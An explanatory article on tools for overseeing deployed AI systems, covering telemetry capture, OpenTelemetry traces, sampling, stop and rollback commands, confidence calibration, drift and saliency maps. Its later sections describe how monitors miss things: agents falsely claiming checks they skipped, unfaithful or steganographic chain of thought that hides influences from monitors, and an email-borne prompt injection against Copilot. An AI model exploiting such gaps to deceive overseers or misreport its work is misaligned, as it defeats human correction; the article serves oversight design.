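# Oversight technology for AI systems: dashboards, warnings and audit logs, and how they fail

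## What oversight technology is and what it is for

Oversight technology is the set of tools people use to monitor an AI system and intervene when it poses a risk. Examples include a dashboard that shows how often a hospital's scan-reading software disagrees with the radiologists, the low-sugar alarm on an insulin pump, and the log that an investigator reads a month after an accident. A person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene is called an overseer. Overseers may work for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) or the one that supplies it (the provider).

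The tools draw on telemetry, the data a system emits about its own operation. A metric is a number someone tracks over time, such as the share of scans the software flags each day. A log is a timestamped record of events in order. An audit log is one that an organisation keeps so that others can check later what happened. A trace links the records of all the steps in one task, so that a reader can follow it from start to finish. An alert is a message to an overseer that something needs attention now.

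Engineers have monitored aircraft, power stations and ordinary software for decades. AI systems add difficulties, which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST, the US standards institute. The same input can produce different outputs, and tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use. A system can also get worse without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, the images change, and software trained on the old ones may start to miss things.

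The tools' job depends on the kind of AI system. A predictive system takes an input and returns an output. Head-CT software, for example, analyses a scan for bleeding in the brain, marks suspect regions, gives a probability and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. A bank might use one to take on new business clients. The agent reads the application, fetches company records, compares the owners' names with sanctions lists, writes to the applicant for missing papers, and opens the account or passes the file to a member of staff. A radiologist can check the CT software's output against the scan, but nobody can check the agent's work from the open account alone, because the account looks the same whether or not the agent ran the sanctions check.

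### The tools and what surrounds them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that separates oversight tools from the AI system, the overseer and the organisation. It came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and its twenty authors include psychologists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. "Deliberate" means that someone has been assigned and trained to do it, so a nurse who happens to notice an odd result is not an overseer. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a tool that produces well-presented reports but does not reduce harm has failed.

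The framework has two layers. The task layer holds the job, the AI system that does it or helps with it, the people who use that system, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer likewise holds a job (reducing risk), the technology that supports it, the overseers, and their organisation. Oversight technology is optional. For example, a senior radiologist can oversee CT software by rereading a sample of printed reports. The layers describe roles, so a radiologist who uses the software and overrides its mistakes belongs to both.

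The line between the AI system and the tools that oversee it is harder to draw than the diagram suggests. In the paper's head-CT case, heat maps and confidence scores are treated both as outputs of the AI system and as tools for catching its errors. A badly calibrated model, one whose stated confidence does not match how often it is right, will produce badly calibrated warnings about itself. The insulin case has a similar weakness. One glucose sensor feeds both the dosing algorithm and the alarm, so a faulty reading can make both go wrong at once, and the patient has to fall back on a finger-prick test or on feeling shaky. The air traffic tools are less vulnerable because they compare predicted flight paths with radar and data-link information. For an overseer, whether a tool has its own source of data probably matters more than which layer it belongs to.

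### A loop at three speeds

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a control loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. For example, a radiologist sees the CT software mark a bleed where the scan shows only a calcification (monitor), judges that the error could send a patient for needless treatment (assess), decides to override the software (decide) and corrects the report (intervene). Doing nothing is also a legitimate decision. An intervention changes the task layer and therefore what the overseer sees next, and the loop starts again.

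The same loop runs in three kinds of oversight.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs as they occur, before they do harm. The radiologist above is doing this, and so is a bank officer who halts one application.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns over many cases. A clinical safety officer notices that false alarms have doubled since a software update, or a bank engineer finds that the agent skips a check whenever a database is slow. The remedy is to retrain, reconfigure or redesign.
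- **Compliance oversight** checks the system against regulations and contracts, and its overseers can demand evidence, order corrections or suspend use. The authors' definition has this happening in real time too, although in their cases compliance staff work largely from audits and incident reports.

Oversight timescales range from continuous monitoring in an air traffic sector, to weekly or monthly systemic reviews in air traffic and radiology, to a clinician's quarterly review of an insulin pump's records. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still act before an output takes effect. That is true of a single bad output, but a radiologist who sees forty scans in a shift cannot tell that the software has become two percentage points worse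 at finding bleeds in older patients. Detecting that decline requires someone to count errors across many scans, usually too late to help the individual patient. An overseer working on one timescale can therefore alert those working on another.

### When monitoring works

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer searches many cues for those that point to trouble, until there is enough evidence to act. For this to work, the information must be available, not hidden, late or scattered across systems. The overseer must then notice it, which a poor interface, too little time or a lapse of attention can prevent. Finally, the overseer must interpret it correctly, which depends on training, prior beliefs and the consequences of a false alarm.

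Suppose the bank's agent skips a sanctions check. If the trace records only the tool calls the agent made, the skipped check leaves no entry and the first condition fails. If the trace records the skip on line 212 of 300, the officer may scroll past it. An officer who sees the line may still mistake it for a harmless duplicate. The client gets the account in all three cases, but the first calls for better recording, the second for a better display and the third for better training.

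Even perfect monitoring does not ensure that an overseer can intervene. The paper adds two conditions for intervention. The overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action must exist. The second condition matters in air traffic control because controllers cannot pause or park an aircraft in flight. Many control centres therefore have a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft.

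### Five things to write down about each tool

Gaube and colleagues turn the framework into a template. For each oversight tool, designers should document:

1. its properties, meaning key characteristics such as whether it works in real time;
2. its functionalities, or what it does;
3. its failure modes, the conditions under which it might fail (the template's own example is data latency, the delay before data becomes usable);
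4. its system interfaces, or how it connects to the AI system;
5. its signals, the ways in which it gets relevant information to the overseer.

Small teams of coauthors then filled in the template for four cases. Three of them are detailed enough to compare.

| Case and kind of oversight | Tools | Signals | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, real-time | Collision and congestion warnings; dashboards of sector load | Colour-coded and flashing alerts; sounds | None entered |
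| Air traffic, systemic | Logs that nobody can alter; incident replay; root-cause analysis | Accuracy rates, error patterns, incident reports | None entered |
| Air traffic, compliance | Unalterable logs; replay; compliance dashboards | Compliance and incident reports | Delayed logging; no way to inspect a breach or trace data across systems |
| Insulin, real-time | Predictive alerts for high and low glucose; trend arrows; tracking of active insulin | Alarms of rising volume; vibration; coloured indicators | Inaccurate sensor; lost signal; flat battery |
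| Insulin, systemic | Cloud dashboards; unalterable logs; simulators | Reports of time below the target range and of frequent automatic suspensions | Gaps from failed syncing; unrecorded exercise or illness |
| Head CT, real-time | Heat maps; bounding boxes; confidence indicators | The same items | Misleading heat maps; poor calibration; too many false positives; scans that never reach the AI server; poor images |
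| Head CT, systemic | Performance dashboards; audit logs of AI outputs and clinicians' responses; case replay | Shifts in alert rates; clusters of discrepancies; odd processing times | Incomplete logs; too little clinical detail; averages that mask serious errors |
| Head CT, compliance | Audit trails; certification records; adverse event reporting | Compliance reports; mandatory notifications; negligence claims | Delayed reports; incomplete data; no traceability across systems |

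Much of the last column concerns data that is late, missing or impossible to connect, and the systemic and compliance rows contain little else. In the head-CT case, a scan that never reaches the AI server gets no flag. Unless the software marks the missing analysis, the radiologist sees the same thing as for a clean scan, which makes this a silent failure, meaning one that gives no sign that it has happened.

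The specialists who designed the template mention false alerts and alert fatigue elsewhere in the collision-warning case, but they left the cells for the tool's failure modes empty. If they can leave out failures they plainly know about, a busy hospital department can too.

The framework works best as a checklist of questions. The evidence for it consists of four cases in which the paper's coauthors filled in their own template, with differences in detail left as they were. They report that it prompted useful reflection and give one concrete though modest benefit. In the fourth case, on AI-scored job interviews, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. No study yet shows that using the template reduces harm. None of the four cases involves an agent like the bank's, and the coauthors concede that real-time oversight, which is central to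 their paper, may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The Act therefore calls for technology that Gaube and colleagues treat as optional. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place.

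The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

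The last item is easy for the head-CT software, because radiologists can switch it off and read the scans themselves. It is much less clear what a safe state would be for the bank's agent when it has written to a client and partly opened an account. Article 14 sets no figures for how fresh an overseer's data must be or how fast a stop must work, and other articles of the Act cover logging.

None of this applies yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier, the National Law Review reported. The law firm Cuatrecasas' briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products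 that already fall under EU safety law. Medical devices belong to the second group, so the duties will apply to high-risk head-CT software from August 2028. The bank's agent would come under the 2027 date if it also assessed people's credit. If it only handles onboarding, whether that date applies depends on exactly what it does.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) say that delays in technical standards and national enforcement structures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also allow the Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Makers of medical software therefore know when they must comply, but may not yet know exactly what will be required.

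### The state of the methods

Standards are late partly because the methods are young. The best evidence for this comes from Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4, which sorts monitoring into six categories by what is measured. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of what people get from the system. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws, standards and guidelines. The sixth category, large-scale impacts, includes whether the system promotes human flourishing. It is hard to see how a dashboard could measure that, and the report lists the lack of suitable metrics as a gap.

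To arrive at the six categories, staff first drafted a set from 23 papers and separately had three language models propose categories from the abstracts. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (The report puts the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The consortium members devised their own categories before seeing the official draft. Two reviewers sorted the statements from all three workshops by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The report carefully records what practitioners and researchers were discussing in mid-2025, but it does not test whether any form of monitoring works.

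Their main finding is that people across the field agree on the need to monitor deployed AI, but that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are "nascent". Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and did not know what was supposed to happen after a tool detected an anomaly. The two frameworks illustrate the terminology problem, because Gaube and colleagues use "compliance oversight" for the work of people with the power to suspend a system, while Rao and colleagues use "compliance monitoring" for a kind of measurement. A hospital or bank that buys a "compliance dashboard" should ask the seller which of the two it supports.

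## How data and commands pass between the AI system and the oversight tools

An oversight tool can use only the data that reaches it. For the bank's onboarding agent, engineers can capture data in four places: the application's own code, a gateway between the application and the model, the model provider's logs, and the surrounding operating system and network. Each place gives a partial record with different gaps.

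### Where to capture the data

The application is the program that runs the agent. It sends text to the model, reads the reply and runs any tool called in it. Developers can add code that records each step, which is called instrumentation. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, shows how a few lines of setup let a library detect common agent frameworks and record their calls. The application usually has the most context, since it holds the client's file number and the identity of the employee who started the task. But it records only what developers have instrumented. Likely gaps include a connector that the bank wrote for an old account system and any program that the agent starts by running code of its own. Because the record comes from the program under oversight, a bug or an intruder there can corrupt both the work and the record of it.

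A gateway is a separate service that relays requests to the model. It can capture the full text of requests and replies from every application that uses it, but it does not run the tools. When the model outputs a call for a sanctions search, the gateway captures the call and, later, whatever result the application passes back to the model. If a faulty application returns yesterday's answer without searching, the gateway's log looks normal. The gateway also does not log traffic that bypasses it. Rao and colleagues note that employees with approved AI tools may still put some questions to services on their personal accounts.

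The model provider keeps records too, and some providers let business customers export part of them through a logging or compliance API. These exports can cover activity that the bank's own code does not record, such as employees' conversations in the provider's chat product. They do not cover other companies' models or tools that run on the bank's servers, and the provider decides which fields to release.

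Finally, the operating system can log which programs start and which files they open, and network equipment can log which machines exchange data. These records are available even if nobody has added logging to the agent itself, but they give little indication of what the activity means. Encryption hides the content of most traffic, so a network log might show that the bank's server contacted the sanctions service at 10:42 but not whose name it looked up.

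Comparing sources can expose errors that a single one would hide. Suppose the agent writes in its final summary that it ran a sanctions search, but it never did. The gateway's log contains the claim, but the application's trace has no such step and the sanctions service has no matching query. Bringing the three records together is often difficult because different organisations hold the data and do not share it, as Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

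### One bank application as a trace

Tools from different vendors can read the same trace only if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a vendor-neutral format for telemetry, proposes a common set in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. These conventions define each field's name and contents. Under the April 2026 text, each step of a task becomes a span. The table follows an invented business application through the agent. Its token counts measure text in short pieces that are often parts of words.

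| Span | What happens | Standard fields | Content the bank must opt in to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent onboarding` | The agent takes on the case; this span encloses all the others | Agent name, ID and version; provider; conversation ID | The agent's instructions |
| `chat` and model name | The model reads the application and asks for company records | Model requested; model that replied; token counts; why the reply ended | The application and the reply |
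| `execute_tool fetch_company` | The application looks up the company | Tool name and type; tool call ID | Company number; the record returned |
| `chat` and model name | The model picks out the owners and asks for a sanctions search | As for the earlier model call | The history so far and the reply |
| `execute_tool search_sanctions` | The application searches the lists | Tool name and type; tool call ID | Names searched; matches returned |
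| `chat` and model name | The model finds that a proof of address is missing and drafts an email | As for the earlier model calls | The history so far and the draft |
| `execute_tool send_email` | The application sends the email | Tool name and type; tool call ID | Recipient and text |

Each span also has a start time, an end time and, if the step failed, a type of error. With the default settings, the bank would know that a sanctions search ran for 0.8 seconds without an error, but not that the agent searched for the company's accountant instead of its owner. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is often sensitive and bulky, and suggests that live systems store it separately, with a reference on the span. The bank can then let engineers read the trace without seeing clients' papers, but an officer who has to judge whether the search was adequate needs access to both the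 trace and the stored content.

Identifiers link the spans in a trace. Every span carries the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of the span that encloses it. The tool call ID connects the model's request for a search to the search itself. When work moves to another service, the application has to send the trace ID with the request.

Suppose the sanctions search runs in a separate service that records its own span but drops the ID. The span then starts a new trace, so an officer who opens the application's trace finds no record from the service and cannot tell whether the search ran. Matching records by time helps little when dozens of applications are in progress at once. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that one non-compliant layer breaks the whole chain.

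The conversation ID similarly links separate traces. In the example, the proof of address arrives four days later and the agent starts a second trace, which ends with `execute_tool open_account`. Without a shared conversation ID, this second trace shows an account opening with no sanctions check. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to fill in the field only when they have the ID readily available, and leaves applications that manage their own history to add it. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the developers of a web publishing system, describes their improvised scheme, which put the identifiers into tags with special prefixes. Every dashboard had to decode the tags and rebuild the groups itself, and a later change added a prefix that no existing tool could read.

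Groves notes that mismatched field names produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message. For example, the database vendor Greptime (2026) records that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under the specification, existing libraries should keep emitting the old version unless users choose the new one, so a search for the new name finds nothing from libraries still using the old version. Even Sentry's guide, which promotes the standard, uses a different field name for cached tokens than the specification does.

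Groves also ranks toolkits by how closely they follow the conventions. Two convert the standard names into their own, one sends numbers as text, and one attaches tool calls to the enclosing span instead of giving them their own spans. A rule that counts sanctions-search spans would count none in data from that last toolkit. The ranking comes from one engineer and no published test supports it, but his advice to inspect the raw spans before trusting a claim of compatibility is easy to follow. Some vendors offer fixes. Honeycomb, for example, documents how to rename fields before they reach its product.

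The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice says they are now in a separate repository, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026. The repository still labelled them as in development and had no official release as of 21 August.

### Push, pull and sampling

With push, the application sends spans to the oversight tools as steps finish. With pull, a tool fetches data on a schedule, for example by requesting new entries from the provider's compliance API every ten minutes. Push suits real-time oversight because data need not wait for the next request. However, if no spans arrive, the agent may be idle or the sender may be broken, so engineers often add a regular "still running" message whose absence can trigger an alert. A failed pull shows at once that the source is not responding, but the tool gets no new data between requests.

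Applications usually collect spans in a buffer and send them as a batch when the buffer fills or a timer runs out. This saves network capacity but delays the data somewhat, and a crash can destroy whatever is in the buffer, including the spans needed to explain the crash.

To save more, a deployer can sample, which means keeping only some sessions. Suppose the bank keeps a random 1% of sessions, and 50 sessions in a month are harmful. Each harmful session has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of capturing at least one is

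1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. For a 95% chance the bank would have to keep about 5.8% of sessions. Even then, someone would have to recognise the harmful session among the harmless ones.

The same 1% sample works well for common faults. If the bank runs 100,000 sessions a month and a tool fails in 5% of them, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimated failure rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. That is precise enough for systemic oversight, but a 1% sample is a poor way to find rare harm.

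A sampler can decide whether to keep a session when it starts or when it ends. Deciding at the start takes few resources, but little information is available then. For model calls, OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model and server address as fields to supply at the start so that samplers can use them, and none of these separates a harmful onboarding from a harmless one. A sampler that decides at the end can keep every session that opened an account or hit an error, but it must hold all the spans until then, which is awkward when an applicant takes four days to reply. Either way, the decision has to cover the whole trace, because a separate 1% draw for each step would leave only fragments. As a compromise, the conventions allow systems to upload content to separate storage even for spans that the sampler discards.

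### What a hosted model keeps out of reach

Many deployers use a model hosted on the provider's servers, sending text and getting text back. The model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, stay with the provider. The full chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, often stays there too, and the deployer gets a summary or nothing. Version 1.41 of the conventions added a field for reasoning tokens, according to Greptime. An officer might therefore learn that the model wrote 6,000 tokens of reasoning before it cleared an owner, but not be able to read them.

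The bank therefore cannot run a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on a hosted model, and it cannot check whether the model noticed a possible sanctions match and dismissed it. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for monitoring the chain of thought for unsafe plans before an agent acts. If the provider withholds that text, only the provider can monitor it. The bank also largely has to trust what it is told about which model responded. The field for the responding model normally holds the name the service returned, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may not be the actual one, because many services use the same interface.

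Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. Deployers of hosted models normally lack that data too. The exercise audited only one model, so it does not show how often a live monitor would fail for lack of that data.

Providers, by contrast, can read activations but cannot see whether the bank opened the account. Sharing logs would help both sides, but the logs may contain personal data that neither can lawfully pass on without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers privacy. A bank that needs the activations can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. It then has to secure and maintain the model, which may be less capable than the provider's.

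### Commands to the agent

Commands travel the other way, from the overseer to the application or the systems it uses. They matter more as agents go from only reading information to taking actions. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or execute transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

An approval step works only if the code that runs the tools holds the action until someone answers. Instructing the agent to ask first is weaker, because the agent may not comply. The officer must see the exact details, such as the account holder and the transfer limit, and the approval must cover only those details so that the agent cannot change them afterwards. The application also needs a default for when nobody answers, and for opening an account that default should be no. Every route to the action needs the same approval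 step, because approval in the main tool protects very little if the agent can also open accounts by uploading a file.

To support pausing, the application must check for a pause command between steps and save its progress. A request already sent to a tool will usually run to completion. Resuming is difficult because earlier results may be out of date. For example, an agent that ran a sanctions search on Monday should repeat it if it resumes on Thursday.

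A stop command has to reach everything the task has started. In Sentry's example trace, a research agent hands work to a writing agent that runs on another company's model. Ending the research agent's program may leave the writing agent running, along with queued jobs and automatic retries. The links between spans help engineers find this remaining work if every layer has passed on the identifiers.

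Even a complete stop does not undo what the agent has done. The model only produces commands as text. Other systems carry them out and keep the results, so the email remains in the applicant's inbox and the account remains in the bank's ledger after the model has shut down. A badly timed stop can also create a new risk. If the agent is stopped after opening an account but before setting its transfer limit, the account has no limit. Reaching the safe state that Article 14 requires therefore takes planning for each stage of the task. For example, the bank could have its account system freeze any account whose onboarding ends halfway.

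If the application ignores a stop command, the bank can revoke the agent's credentials, the keys and passwords it uses to log in to other systems. The account system then refuses the agent's next request. The agent needs its own credentials for this, because revoking a login it shares with the branch software would also lock out the branches, and staff would hesitate to do that. Some systems check a login once and then accept a temporary pass until it expires, so the agent may keep its access for a while. Revocation also doesn't cancel jobs that other systems have already accepted.

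Rolling back means restoring what the agent changed, so the bank needs the previous values and a working way to put them back. It also needs the tool arguments and results, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Without them, a trace may show that the agent updated forty client files but not what it wrote in them. Some actions cannot be undone. The bank cannot unsend an email, and if it closes an account, the money may already have left. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026. Closing such a leak does not retrieve the copies people have made. Reinstalling an earlier version of an agent, which software teams also call a rollback, changes only its future behaviour.

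Confirmation of any command the officer gives should come from a source other than the agent. For example, an entry in the account system's log is better evidence that the agent has lost access than a message from the agent's application.

### Who is responsible, and how much to record

At a typical bank, one team would run the application, another the gateway, and a third the network logs and credentials, while compliance officers would approve accounts. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* draws on a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 38% of them said their organisation had not clearly defined who owned and was accountable for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main challenge in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. While 85% called visibility into hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) important,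 only 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively.

Splunk, which belongs to Cisco, sells monitoring software and benefits from evidence that companies need more of it. The answers are also self-reported, so they cannot show whether unclear ownership led to more harm. But they suggest that many organisations would still have to work out who may stop an agent while it kept running.

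Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank. They give no figures for the bank, but a rough estimate suggests that storage is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose the bank handles 5,000 applications a day, each with 20 model calls, and each call adds 1,000 tokens. Software typically resends the whole history with each call, so a full log repeats it. That comes to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens per application, of which only 20,000 are new. At four bytes per token, the bank would store about 4 gigabytes a day, plus any scanned documents, which an ordinary disk can hold.

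The larger bills probably come from vendors that charge by volume, from protecting personal data and from examining the contents of the logs. Elastic's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, another vendor's survey, found that 67% of more than 500 IT decision-makers had faced unexpected costs or overages from monitoring tools. Examining everything in real time is even more expensive. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen model outputs for policy violations, at first increased the computing needed to run the model by 23%, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

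Their answer is to tier monitoring by risk, with detailed logs for high-stakes agents and lighter ones elsewhere. They offer two precedents. Anthropic cut its overhead to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the check flags. Network engineers cut theirs by logging only a sample of traffic, for example one packet in every thousand. Anthropic's design gives every output some examination, although the overhead figure does not measure how much the light check misses. Packet sampling leaves most traffic unexamined, so the odds are like those in the 1% example.

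Choosing an agent's tier carries its own risk, and it is safer to base the choice on what the agent can read, change and send than on the job it was bought to do. Srikumar and Nguyen seem to treat the task as decisive when they contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loans. But they also describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that allowed an attacker to email it instructions to send out a user's sensitive files.

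For the bank, that would mean keeping the standard fields for every session, and the full arguments and results for every action that opens an account, sends a message or changes a client's file. It could keep only a sample of the text from routine steps. This costs more than sampling everything, but it preserves the records needed to approve an action or roll it back.

Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits only stop the failures someone has predicted. Sorting agents into risk tiers also depends on prediction, so the bank should review a few full sessions, chosen at random, from its low-risk agents to check that they belong in that tier.

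## What the signals reveal about the model

A complete trace of the bank's agent shows what it did, but not whether its decision was right or what led to it. To assess those, an overseer needs signals about the model itself. Some require only the model's inputs and outputs, while others require the text it writes while reasoning or the numbers inside it.

### Confidence scores

For each scan, the head-CT software computes a raw number and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The score looks like the probability of a bleed, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it is one. If the software is well calibrated, 80% of the scans that score 0.8 contain a bleed, and the same holds for every other score s:

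P(bleed | score = s) = s

To test this, the hospital can sort past scans into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that really had a bleed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all scans) × |average score − actual share of bleeds|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 scans.

| Scans in group | Average score | Actual share of bleeds | Gap |
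|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

ECE = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.038

That error sounds small only because the 800 easy scans dominate the average. On the scans where a radiologist is most likely to rely on the score, it is 15 percentage points too high. A low ECE also doesn't make a score useful. In this example, 144 of the 1,000 scans contain a bleed, so software that gave every scan a score of 0.144 would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help tell one scan from another.

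Calibration can also fail when the software is used in a new place. Suppose a score of 0.5 is accurate at the hospital, where 14.4% of scans contain a bleed, and the hospital then installs the software in an outpatient clinic where only 5% do. If bleeds and healthy brains look the same in both places, the screen at the clinic will still show 50% for a scan whose true probability of containing a bleed is about 24% by Bayes' rule.

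Language models are harder to check. They compute a probability for each possible next token, but a high probability for the words "no match found" means only that those words were a likely continuation, not that the company's owner is absent from the sanctions list. If the bank asks the model how sure it is, the answer is also generated text. The bank would have to check that answer, like any other score, against real outcomes, which can take weeks to arrive.

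### Input drift

While it waits for outcomes, a deployer can check whether the inputs still resemble those on which the system performed well. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital divides a feature such as patient age into bands, then compares each band's share of scans in a reference period (e) with its share now (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The index is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Suppose the shares of young, middle-aged and old patients go from 30%, 40% and 30% to 20%, 40% and 40%. Then

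PSI = (−0.10 × ln 0.667) + 0 + (0.10 × ln 1.333) ≈ 0.069

Practitioners often treat a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. These cut-offs are conventions, and they ignore sample size. With ten bands, a large reference set and no real change, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of recent scans. For 100 scans that is 0.09, just under the 0.1 cut-off, so a small hospital that computes the index every week will mostly see noise.

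Even a real shift may be harmless. If the hospital starts scanning more young patients whose images are easy to read, PSI rises and accuracy may rise too. Accuracy can also fall while PSI stays near zero. For example, a bank's credit model may receive applications with the same mix of ages, incomes and loan sizes as last year, while more borrowers default because interest rates have risen.

PSI can miss changes in the inputs too, because teams usually compute it for one feature at a time. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 70, half the scans come from a new scanner, and both age groups use the two scanners equally. The hospital then sends all its over-70s to the new scanner and everyone else to the old one. Both features still split 50–50, so both indices are zero, but the share of scans of older patients on the new scanner has doubled from 25% to 50%. If the software misreads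 those scans, neither index will give a warning.

Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the notable challenges in monitoring. A high population stability index (PSI) is a good reason to check a sample of outputs by hand, though manual checks are still worthwhile when the PSI is low.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect the output. One way to make it is to compute how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

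saliency of pixel i = |∂score / ∂pixel i|

One way to map how sensitive bleed-detection software is to each part of a brain scan is to cover the image one patch at a time and record how far the software's score falls. If the brightest colours on the map lie over a text label in the corner of the scan, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the flag. Colours over a white spot in the brain show that the spot drove the score, but not whether it is a bleed or a harmless calcification. Maps are least useful when the software misses a bleed, because a scan with a low score may have no highlighted region.

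Some saliency maps reflect the image more than the model. Engineers can check for this by replacing the model's learned parameters with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the outlines stay the same, the map depends little on what the model has learned.

Whether saliency maps help people catch wrong outputs is a separate question. Gaube and colleagues say only that explainability and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight, and they cite earlier research showing that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs. A trial of saliency maps has to count the errors people catch, because overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Suppose the software is right on 90 of 100 scans. Without maps, radiologists accept 80 of the 90 correct outputs and catch 6 of the 10 wrong ones. With maps, they accept 88 and catch 3. Their accuracy rises from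 86% to 91%, but they catch half as many wrong outputs. A hospital should ask the seller for both overall accuracy and the share of wrong outputs caught.

### Chain of thought

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, so on a long problem it writes out intermediate results and uses them as input for later steps. This chain of thought works partly as a scratchpad, and a plan too complex to carry out without one should leave traces in it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading these traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

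The text need not match the computation. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds of mismatch, which require different tests:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the text mentions it when it changes the answer.
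- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words themselves do not reflect that computation. Here researchers alter the text and check whether performance suffers as expected.
- The exact wording may carry hidden content, which is called steganography. Researchers paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

Many of the published figures come from hint tests. At the bank, a hint might be an applicant's email claiming that a lawyer has ruled out a sanctions match. The agent might then clear the owner, citing a different date of birth in its chain of thought but never mentioning the email. If the agent would have refused without the email, the officer has read a misleading account of the decision.

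*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a review of this research in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives the results of Anthropic's tests from April 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 41,832 runs of 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that involved social pressure.

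What a monitor catches also depends on which text it reads. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that sees only the final answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning text acknowledges a misleading hint. A bank whose provider withholds the reasoning can monitor only the final answer. In another 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an effect, neither text acknowledged it.

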